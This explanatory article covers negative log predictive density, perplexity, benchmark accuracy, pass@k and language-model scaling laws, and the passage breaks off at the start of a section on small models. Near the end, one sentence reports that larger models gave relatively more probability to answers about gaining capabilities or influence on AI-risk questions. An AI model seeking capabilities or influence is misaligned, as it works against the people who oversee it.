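# Negative log predictive density and benchmark accuracy as measures of generative models across training compute

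## What does negative log predictive density measure, and what does accuracy measure?

Negative log predictive density (NLPD) and benchmark accuracy are two ways of scoring a generative model, a program trained on a large body of text, images or measurements that can produce more of the same kind. NLPD rates the model by the probability it gives to data not used in its training. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model gets right. Developers track both as they use more computation for training, partly to judge whether the extra computation is worthwhile, but one can improve when the other does not.

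The best-known generative models are language models. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, often words or pieces of words, which the model processes as a sequence. At every position, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next in a very large collection of text. The resulting base model continues documents well but follows instructions unreliably. Post-training then adjusts the base model on narrower material, such as sample answers, human preferences between answers, and problems with checkable solutions.

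Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOPs per parameter per token of training text. By that rule, training a model with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) used this number of parameters and tokens for most of its experiments.

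### The formula and its units

Take N pieces of held-out data, meaning data that played no part in training, and call them y₁ to y_N. Let q(yₙ | xₙ) be the probability that the model gave to yₙ after seeing xₙ. For a language model yₙ is a token and xₙ is the text before it. Then

$$\mathrm{NLPD} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln q(y_n \mid x_n).$$

For discrete outcomes such as tokens, q is a probability, so each term is zero or more, and lower is better. For continuous outcomes such as temperature, q is a probability density, the height of the model's probability curve at the observed value. A density can exceed 1, so the NLPD of continuous data can be negative.

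Definitions vary slightly between papers. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses the same average without the minus sign, so higher is better, and calls it test log-likelihood. *Short-term Prediction and Filtering of Solar Power Using State-Space Gaussian Processes* (2023) defines NLPD as the sum over the test points, without dividing by N, so its values grow with the size of the test set.

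Suppose a held-out text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 as they came up. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, so the NLPD is their average, 1.386 nats per token, the nat being the unit of a natural logarithm. With logarithms to base 2, the terms are 1, 2 and 3, and the average is 2 bits per token. Dividing nats by 0.693 converts them to bits.

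Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the NLPD per token. Here it is e^1.386, or 2² with the NLPD in bits, which is 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over four tokens at every step would get the same score, so perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely choices the model faces. It is also one over the geometric mean of the probabilities. Here their product, 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125, is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4.

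The success rate from guessing the most likely outcome can be higher than 1 divided by the perplexity. If one outcome has probability 0.9 and another 0.1, a perfect forecast has a perplexity of 1.38, and 1/1.38 is 72 percent, but guessing the likelier outcome succeeds 90 percent of the time. The same happens with real text. In 1992 the best published model of the Brown Corpus, a million words of American English, had a perplexity of about 247 per word, yet guessing "the" at every word would have been right about 7 percent of the time, far more often than 1 in 247.

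Perplexity also depends on whether the losses are averaged before or after they are exponentiated. *Promises, Outlooks and Challenges of Diffusion Language Modeling* (2024) reports different perplexities from an earlier paper for the same model because it averages the sequence losses first, while the earlier paper exponentiated each sequence's loss and then averaged. For two sequences with losses of 1 and 3 nats, averaging first gives a perplexity of 7.4, and exponentiating first gives 11.4. Both orders led to the same conclusion in that comparison, but a reader who compared figures across the two papers would see a difference that the models did not cause.

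### Why the floor is above zero

An NLPD of zero would require the model to give probability 1 to every token that appears. For almost any real data no model can do this, and a short derivation shows how much is out of reach. Let p be the true distribution of the data and q the model's distribution. The expected NLPD is the average of −ln q(y) over outcomes drawn from p. Adding and subtracting ln p(y) splits it in two:

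$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The term H(p) is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable they are. It does not depend on the model q, so it is the irreducible term of the NLPD. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is the negative of the sum of p ln(q/p). Because ln x is at most x − 1, that sum is at most the sum of q − p, which is at most zero, so the KL divergence is never negative. It is zero only when q and p are equal.

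For text, p is the distribution of the next token given everything before it. After "She ordered a cup of", several words could come next, so even the best possible model, which would give each word its true probability, would have a positive NLPD.

Nobody knows p for natural text, so nobody can compute its entropy directly or tell how much of an NLPD of 2 bits per token is due to the model's error. Comparing models is easier because the entropy is the same for every model that predicts the same data in the same units. It cancels when one expected NLPD is subtracted from another, leaving exactly the difference in KL divergence. Deshpande and colleagues' main argument for the measure is that the model with the lower expected NLPD is closer to the true distribution in KL divergence.

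A test set gives only an estimate of the expected score. If the test points are independent draws from p, their average score converges to the expected score as the number of points N grows, even when the model's assumptions are wrong. Deshpande and colleagues use a 95 percent interval that extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the log scores divided by √N. In their examples with 10,000 test points, two standard errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.16. For text, an interval that treated every token as independent would usually be too narrow, because tokens in the same document depend on each other.

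The data have to be held out because a model fits its own training data better than it fits new data from the same source. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) point out in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* that this gap exists even when the family of models includes the true one.

### Why an honest forecast scores best

The KL divergence is zero only when q equals p, so the same identity implies that a forecaster gets the lowest expected NLPD by stating the probabilities they believe. This property makes NLPD a strictly proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

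In *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), the statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates, and noted its connection with information theory. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology developed scoring rules of this kind into a general method for assessing probabilistic forecasts during the 1970s.

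The logarithm matters because simply averaging the probabilities that a model gave to what happened would reward exaggeration. If an event happens 60 percent of the time, a forecaster who states probability q has an expected score of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. Gneiting and Raftery show the same defect in the continuous version of this linear score, which favours forecasts that put too much density on the most likely values.

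A different example puts NLPD beside accuracy. An event happens 90 percent of the time, and four models give it four different probabilities.

| Probability the model gives the event | Expected NLPD (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Accuracy when guessing the likelier outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.80 | 0.362 | 0.037 | 90% |
| 0.98 | 0.409 | 0.084 | 90% |
| 0.55 | 0.618 | 0.293 | 90% |

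The entropy is 0.325 nats, and only the model that predicts the true probabilities has an expected negative log predictive density that low. All four models have the same accuracy. Gneiting and Raftery classify accuracy, which they call the zero-one score, as proper but not strictly proper, because predicting the true probabilities gets the best expected score, but so does any other forecast with the same most likely outcome.

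NLPD penalizes confident errors heavily. An outcome adds 4.6 nats to the sum if the model gave it probability 0.01, and 9.2 if the model gave it 0.0001. A single outcome with probability zero makes the whole score infinite. *Exploring Prediction Uncertainty in Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2016) explains that the more confident of two models gets the worse NLPD when both are equally far off, while the less confident one does when both are close to the truth.

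The logarithmic score is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. Gelman and colleagues cite José Bernardo's 1979 result that it is the only rule both local and proper, apart from rescaling. Whether locality is desirable is debatable. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have preferred rules that give credit for near misses, so that a forecast of 20 degrees beats a forecast of 5 when the temperature turns out to be 21. NLPD gives no such credit, so if the next word is "sofa", probability assigned to "couch" counts no more than probability assigned to "quantum".

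### The coding reading

In data compression, NLPD corresponds to code length. An efficient code gives shorter codewords to more likely symbols, and the ideal length for a symbol of probability q is −log₂ q bits. In the three-token example, the codewords would be 1, 2 and 3 bits long, for a total of 6 bits. Conversely, any code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity implies a probability distribution in which a codeword of length L has probability 2^−L.

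NLPD in bits per token is the average number of bits per token in the compressed text. A file of a million tokens takes 250,000 bytes at 2 bits per token and 237,500 bytes at 1.9. Each codeword must be a whole number of bits long, and the ideal length seldom is, but arithmetic coding encodes the whole file as one number and comes within about two bits of the ideal total. The file size does not include the model, which both sender and receiver need.

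In the identity, the entropy is the average length under the best possible code, and the KL divergence is the extra length from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. Dividing the compressed length in bits by the number of bytes in the original text, instead of the number of tokens, gives bits per byte.

### Where the name comes from

Language model researchers rarely use the term NLPD. They say validation loss, test loss, cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood instead. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) reports the "cross-entropy test loss" of models trained on GitHub code, measured on held-out code. This loss is the quantity in the formula above.

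The longer name comes from Bayesian statistics, where an analyst starts with a prior distribution over a model's parameters and updates it on data to get a posterior distribution. The prediction for a new observation then averages over all the parameter values that remain plausible:

$$q(y \mid D) = \int q(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta .$$

This is the posterior predictive density, where D is the training data and θ the parameters. Its logarithm at a new observation is the log predictive density. A language model normally has a single set of trained parameters, so q(y | θ) replaces the integral. Deshpande and colleagues treat this as another case of the same definition.

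The simplification lets a language model compute its probabilities exactly, and one pass over a text gives the probability of every token in it. Bayesian analysts usually have to approximate the integral by averaging over random draws from the posterior. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, show that this approximation can be extremely variable and badly biased when the test data contain outliers. They consider the problem serious because log predictive scores have become the usual basis for choosing between Bayesian models.

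The abbreviation NLPD spread through work on Gaussian processes, a regression method whose prediction at each point is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ². For such a prediction each term of the NLPD is

$$-\ln q(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Negative log predictive density gives squared error more weight when the predicted variance is small, and its logarithm term keeps a model from offsetting its errors by predicting a huge variance. The 2016 paper on machine translation credits the measure to Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge*, the report on a competition that scored predictions together with their uncertainty rather than point estimates alone.

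The documentation for GPyTorch, a software library for Gaussian processes, describes NLPD as the most standard probabilistic metric for these models and includes an example that illustrates the entropy floor. The data are a sine wave plus random noise of variance 0.04. Training for 50 steps lowers the model's NLPD on 51 test points from 0.88 to −0.21. The noise has an entropy of about −0.19 nats per point, which is the lowest NLPD a model can achieve on average, so the trained model had almost no room to improve. Its score is slightly below the floor because an average over only 51 points can vary by chance.

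### Benchmark accuracy and its scoring rules

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether a response is right, and accuracy is the share of tasks that pass. The rule is difficult to write because a correct answer can take many forms. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) observe that the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. They call this the Key Problem. Their testing software, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, takes three kinds of measurement from a model: the probability of a given string after a given prompt, the average log probability of a whole dataset, and freely generated text. NLPD is computed from the dataset average, and accuracy from the other two.

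For multiple-choice questions, the software can score the listed answers without having the model write one. It adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each answer and takes the answer with the highest total as the model's choice. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, because every extra token lowers the total. Qian and colleagues describe two common corrections. One divides the total by the number of characters in the answer. The other subtracts the log probability that the answer would have without the question, so that a phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common.

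The rule records only which option has the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.004 and the three wrong ones 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, with the remaining 0.99 spread over continuations that are not on the list. It gets full marks, as does a stronger model that gives the correct answer 0.9. The NLPD of the correct answer would be 5.5 nats for the weaker model and 0.1 for the stronger one. Qian and colleagues also test two scores that keep more of this information. One is the probability of the correct answer itself, which is 0.004 for the weaker model, and the other is its share of the probability on the listed options, which is 0.4.

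Question format also affects accuracy. In a cloze format, the model sees only the question, and the software scores the full text of each answer. In a multiple-choice format, the model sees all the answers with letters beside them, and the software scores the letters. Biderman and colleagues ran five base models in both formats on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. Mistral-7B scored 50.1 percent in the cloze format and 72.4 percent with lettered answers, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0 to 26.6 percent. Mistral-7B led Llama-2-7B by about 7 points in one format and 30 in the other. Qian and colleagues tested six Norwegian models in two setups that differed in format, length correction, score and averaging method, and the setups ranked the models in largely opposite orders. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret without their scoring rules.

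In exact-match scoring, the model writes an answer and a program compares it with the reference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, describes this as the standard method after post-training, whereas developers more often score listed options during pretraining, when the model has not yet learned to answer in a question-and-answer format. The program may require a fixed phrase such as "The answer is:" or search the output for the answer string, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if the wording is unexpected.

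How much accuracy reflects the model's distribution depends on how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, so each question yields one fixed output. Say the reference answer is "42", and the model gives probability 0.5 to writing exactly that, 0.3 to "The answer is 42" and 0.1 to "forty-two". Greedy decoding writes "42" every time and gets full marks, as it would if the probability of "42" were 0.99. Sampling from the full distribution passes an exact-match grader 50 percent of the time and a grader that searches for "42" 80 percent of the time. The expected score under sampling is the total probability of every output that the grader accepts. The NLPD of the reference answer depends only on the probability of that exact wording, and here it is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats.

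Biderman and colleagues note that many companies that sell access to their models do not reveal token probabilities. Without these probabilities, outside researchers cannot compute an NLPD or score listed options, so they can only grade generated text.

**Pass@k.** Code allows a better check because a grader can run it. Chen and colleagues built HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests, however it is written. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Chen and colleagues show three sample problems on which their 12-billion-parameter model, Codex, succeeds with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For these problems, the formula gives pass@10 values of more than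 0.999, about 0.84 and about 0.05.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

As the number of attempts k grows, pass@k stops distinguishing easy problems from moderately hard ones and starts to show small differences among very hard ones. Pass@1, averaged over random samples, estimates the success probability itself. Pass@k does not measure how the model divided its probability among the programs that failed, at any value of k.

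In practice s is unknown. Drawing exactly k programs per problem and checking for a success gives a noisy result, and putting an estimated s into the formula gives one that is too low on average, because the curve flattens as s rises. Chen and colleagues draw n = 200 programs, count the c that pass, and compute the chance that a random k of the 200 would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

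Accuracy on a benchmark is an average over its problems. Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2 percent with 100. A version trained further on standalone functions had three accuracies on the same benchmark: 37.7 percent with one attempt, 77.5 percent when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded, and 44.5 percent when the software generated 100 programs and submitted only the one with the highest average log probability per token.

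Sampling settings also affect measured accuracy. Temperature is a setting that sharpens the model's distribution when low and flattens it when high. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a hundred attempts help more when they differ from one another. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports pass@1 under greedy decoding, which produces one fixed program per problem. A problem that random samples solve 17 percent of the time then counts as either solved or unsolved, depending on whether the greedy program works.

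## How does NLPD change as training compute grows?

The NLPD of language models falls smoothly as training compute grows, but each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last. Researchers describe the curve with a scaling law, a formula with a few constants that they fit to the NLPD of many trained models. To plan a large run, developers train a series of small models, fit the constants, and predict the NLPD of a model that is too expensive to train more than once.

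### From Kaplan's law to Hoffmann's

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. NLPD followed a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplied the NLPD by the same fraction:

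$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here L is the NLPD in nats per token, C is the training compute when split optimally between model size and data, and C_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the compute lowers the NLPD by 3.4 percent, and halving the NLPD takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Similar laws held for the number of parameters when data were plentiful (exponent 0.076) and for the amount of data when the model was large (exponent 0.095). Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from the trends at the upper end, though they noted that the curve had to flatten before it reached zero.

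The scaling laws of Kaplan et al. (2020) implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann et al. (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters and normally declines over a run. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same schedule, so a model scored partway through a run still had a high learning rate and did worse than if its run had been planned for that length. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. Many of Kaplan's models were also much smaller, with under 100 million parameters.

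To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. They published scores for 19 parts of the Pile, a collection of varied text, and Chinchilla had a lower NLPD than Gopher on all of them.

### The three terms of Hoffmann's formula

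Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the results of their runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible term, which should equal the entropy of the text. The model-size term, A/N^α, is the extra NLPD that even a perfectly trained model with only N parameters would have. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra NLPD from stopping after a limited number of updates on a limited sample of text.

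The fit used training losses rather than losses on a separate test set. Hoffmann and colleagues consider this harmless because their models saw almost all of the text only once, so the loss on each batch came from a model that had not yet learned from it. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, divide the NLPD above the entropy differently, into the error on the training text and the gap between training and held-out text. They note that this gap is extremely small in practice when models see their data about once. They also prove an upper limit on the gap, which is about 1.8 nats per token for a typical large model. This is far above the real gap, but the limit tightens as compute-optimal models grow.

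The paper by Hoffmann and colleagues gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) report the more precise values E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, which they found in comments in the Hoffmann paper's source file. Rounding β to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

With the precise constants, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a predicted NLPD of

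$$1.693 + \frac{406.4}{(10^9)^{0.3392}} + \frac{410.7}{(2\times10^{10})^{0.2849}} = 1.693 + 0.360 + 0.477 = 2.531.$$

For 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the sum is 1.693 + 0.165 + 0.248 = 2.106. The table continues the series at 20 tokens per parameter, so each row uses 100 times the compute of the row above. The last column uses the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained when they repeated the fit.

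| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted NLPD | Irreducible share | Predicted NLPD, re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.360 | 0.477 | 2.531 | 67% | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.165 | 0.248 | 2.106 | 80% | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.075 | 0.129 | 1.897 | 89% | 1.955 |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.035 | 0.067 | 1.795 | 94% | 1.878 |

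Each 100-fold increase in compute roughly halves the part of the NLPD above the irreducible term, from 0.84 to 0.41, 0.20 and 0.10. The NLPD itself therefore falls by less each time, first by 0.42, then by 0.21 and 0.10. Lowering the NLPD by 1 percent takes about 22 percent more compute for the smallest model in the table and about 3.6 times the original compute for the largest.

The irreducible term also matters more as compute grows. The two fits estimate it at 1.69 and 1.82, but their predicted NLPDs for the smallest model agree to within 0.001 because the re-fit's smaller data term offsets its higher irreducible term. For the trillion-parameter model, the predictions differ by 0.08, almost as much as the 0.10 that further training could remove under the original fit.

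### Why the exponents differ

Kaplan's compute exponent is 0.050, while the part of the NLPD above the floor in Hoffmann's formula falls with an exponent of about 0.15. The two numbers describe different quantities. Write the NLPD as L = E + R, where R is the reducible part. If R falls in proportion to C^−γ, then 1 percent more compute lowers R by γ percent, but it lowers L by only γ × R/L percent. With γ at 0.15, the apparent exponent of the whole NLPD is

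- 0.051 at 1 billion parameters, where R is a third of the total
- 0.030 at 10 billion
- 0.016 at 100 billion
- 0.009 at 1 trillion.

The exponent of a fitted pure power law therefore depends on the range of models in the fit. At 1 billion parameters, near the top of Kaplan's range, Hoffmann's constants imply almost exactly Kaplan's exponent. The match is partly luck, since the two groups used different text and tokenizers, but it explains how a curve with a floor could look straight on Kaplan's logarithmic plots. If the 0.050 trend continued from the first row of the table, the NLPD would drop below Hoffmann's irreducible term with about 3,000 times more compute.

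Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the bend directly in their curve of lowest NLPD against compute. When they fitted straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of its points, the lines had different slopes.

### How well the data pin down the constants

Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI did not have Hoffmann's data, so they recovered 240 usable runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published figure. Their fit was better than the original, even when the original's constants were left unrounded. One of the original paper's lead authors explained that the software stopped searching too early because the team averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them.

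The difference affects how developers should divide compute between parameters and training tokens. For a fixed amount of compute, the best split is where 1 percent more parameters would lower the NLPD as much as 1 percent more tokens, which happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. In the re-fit, both sides are 0.056 for 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, so 20 tokens per parameter is about right. In the original fit they are 0.056 and 0.071, so more tokens per parameter would be better. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original constants imply around 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 20, in line with their two other estimation methods.

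Hoffmann's original paper reported a narrow interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later re-extracted the figure and found an interval about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the published width. The central estimate was about 0.50, so Hoffmann's main conclusion, that model size and data should grow together, still held.

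### How far the laws extrapolate

In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) tested how well Hoffmann's formula extrapolates to larger runs, using data that Besiroglu and colleagues had extracted. The formula fitted the full dataset well. When Li and Maddison fitted it only to low-compute runs, the largest of which used one-fiftieth of the compute of the largest test run, its predictions for the large runs became noticeably worse.

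They then trained their own models, with up to 2 billion parameters and up to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. On these, Hoffmann's formula extrapolated well to about 20 times the compute in the fit, but poorly at 100 times and beyond. Li and Maddison propose an alternative that they call the Noisy Quadratic System:

$$L = E + \sum_{n>N}\frac{P}{n^{p}} + \sum_{n\le N}\frac{P}{n^{p}}\left(1-\frac{Q}{n^{q}}\right)^{2K} + \text{noise}(N,B,K)$$

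The formula treats training as gradually correcting an infinite list of errors, where the n-th initially adds P/n^p to the NLPD. A model with N parameters can correct only the first N errors, so training never reduces the first sum. The second sum is what remains of the correctable errors after K updates. Each update removes a fixed fraction of each of these errors, and the fraction is smaller for errors further down the list. The noise term comes from the randomness of learning from small batches of text, and it shrinks as the batch size B grows. Li and Maddison regard Hoffmann's formula as an approximation, without the noise term, to models of this kind.

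Both formulas were fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs and tested on runs with up to 1,000 times as much compute. The square root of each formula's mean squared error gives its typical error as a percentage of the NLPD.

| Formula | Error on the runs used for fitting | Error on larger runs, varying model size | Error on larger runs, varying batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 1% | 10% | 17% |
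| Noisy Quadratic System | 4% | 5% | 6% |

Hoffmann's formula was more accurate than the new formula on the small runs and less accurate on the large ones. The new formula has up to eight constants, compared with five in Hoffmann's, but its error barely grew outside the fitted range, so the extra constants did not cause overfitting. It was also fitted to additional data from runs with different batch sizes, which Hoffmann's formula cannot use. All of these models were small by current standards and used a vocabulary of only 3,000 tokens.

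Li and Maddison found that the fitted irreducible term can be a poor estimate of entropy. They fitted their formula to two sets of models trained on the same text with different training algorithms and learning-rate schedules. The irreducible term was 1.12 nats in one fit and 0.45 in the other. Training a model differently cannot change the entropy of the text, so at least one of these values is far off.

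Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that extrapolation can be unreliable even if the formula has the right shape. They applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and compared the predictions at up to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed 14-fold to 146-fold in the predicted compute needed to reach a target NLPD. Some of this spread arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit, with errors 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible. But on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1 percent of the lowest possible error still differed 75-fold. These ratios are large partly because the curve is flat, so a small disagreement about NLPD corresponds to a large one about compute.

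Forecasts can still be very accurate. Marin, an open project that trains language models, fitted a scaling law to the smaller models of its Delphi series and registered a prediction for the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and used 10²³ FLOPs. According to the model card for one of the smaller models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the prediction was within 0.2 percent of the final NLPD and took 300 times less compute than the run. With Hoffmann's constants, an error of that size corresponds to a difference of about 9 percent in compute. This is good evidence for Marin's training recipe and fit, but the Delphi runs were also one of Mlodozeniec and Frei's four datasets, and a single correct forecast does not show that the data ruled out other curves.

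### Which part of the NLPD follows a power law?

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, offer a different explanation for the slowdown in large models. They start from the rank of the correct token, counting how many other tokens the model considered more likely. This count, e, is 0 when the model's first choice was right. They then group all predictions by e. Let p_e be the share of predictions in each group, and Q_e the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens in that group. Let S be the sum of all the Q_e, and let q_e be Q_e/S. The NLPD then splits exactly into three parts:

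$$\mathrm{NLPD} = \underbrace{-\sum_e p_e \ln p_e}_{\text{error-entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_e p_e \ln\frac{p_e}{q_e}}_{\text{self-alignment}} - \underbrace{\ln S}_{\text{confidence}}$$

Suppose the correct token is the model's first choice half the time, its second choice a quarter of the time and its third choice a quarter of the time, and the model gives these choices mean probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The error-entropy is 1.040 nats and self-alignment is 0.040 nats. The mean probabilities have a sum S of 0.875, and subtracting the logarithm of S adds 0.134 nats. The total is 1.213 nats, the same as the NLPD from the usual formula.

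Error-entropy depends only on how the model ranks the tokens, and it falls as the model ranks the correct token near the top more consistently. Self-alignment measures how far the model's probabilities are from its own pattern of errors. Confidence grows when the model gives more probability to correct tokens at each rank.

Yan and colleagues calculated the three parts of NLPD (error-entropy, self-alignment and confidence) for 32 models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families, on text from Wikipedia, the web and GitHub. They fitted a power law in the number of parameters, not in compute, and measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. Across all the models combined, R² was 0.72 to 0.90 for error-entropy, 0.22 to 0.36 for self-alignment and under 0.05 for confidence. They conclude that only error-entropy follows a robust power law. Error-entropy made up almost 90 percent of NLPD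 in small models, and its share declined as models grew. They think this is why the NLPD of large models falls more slowly than a power law would predict.

Error-entropy contrasts clearly with the other two parts, but its advantage over the NLPD itself is small. The NLPD had an R² of 0.67 to 0.87 over the same models, and it fitted slightly better than error-entropy for the Pythia and GPT-2 families on web text. The power law for error-entropy must also eventually flatten to a floor, because text is partly random and even a perfect model would often rank the correct token second or third.

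### Different kinds of text improve at different rates

An average over a test set can hide large differences within it. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text, and found that the NLPD on each differed from that on web text by a roughly constant amount. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, looked more closely, with 255 models trained on 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. They trained 85 models on each of three collections of text and fitted a power law to the ratio between the NLPDs on two kinds of test material:

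$$\frac{L_{\text{other}}}{L_{\text{baseline}}} = g\,C^{\Delta}$$

The constant g reflects the initial gap, and Δ is the baseline's exponent minus the other material's exponent. A negative Δ means the other material improves faster, so the ratio falls as compute grows.

Held and colleagues measured the NLPD of the correct answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. As compute grew 100-fold, the NLPD of models trained on Nemotron-CC, a mixture of web pages and synthetic rewordings, fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and mathematics questions and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions. These declines correspond to exponents of about 0.10 and 0.15, and the gap between the two groups of questions shrank from 29 percent to 3 percent. For models trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages, the gap narrowed only from 21 to 12 percent, so how fast NLPD falls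 depends on the training data as well as on the subject.

Other gaps did not close so consistently. Held and colleagues also compared bits per byte on samples of written English from different countries with those on American English. Some national varieties improved faster than American English and others more slowly. Varieties from countries with more English-speaking internet users improved faster (correlation 0.82 to 0.84), plausibly because more of their text was in the training data. On questions about AI risks, models with more compute gave relatively more probability to answers that involved gaining capabilities or influence, but not to answers in the adversarial group.

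Held and colleagues' formula has no term for irreducible loss, so Δ can reflect a difference in entropy as well as a difference in learning. If two kinds of text have irreducible losses of 1 and 2 nats, and the reducible loss falls from 0.8 to 0.4 nats on both, the NLPD falls by 22 percent on the first and 14 percent on the second. The ratio of the second NLPD to the first then rises from 1.56 to 1.71, although the model learned equally well on both. This effect cannot explain the convergence between the humanities and the sciences with Nemotron-CC, because the absolute gap also shrank, from 0.71 to 0.05 nats.

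## Why do researchers track NLPD rather than benchmark accuracy?

To fit a scaling law, researchers have to measure small differences between small models, which is hard to do with benchmark accuracy. Small models often score no better than random guessing, and an ordinary benchmark's sampling error can be as large as the gains being studied. NLPD largely avoids both problems, so researchers use it to choose between training methods and to plan large runs, though it is less useful for judging what a finished model can do.

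### Small models that score at chance

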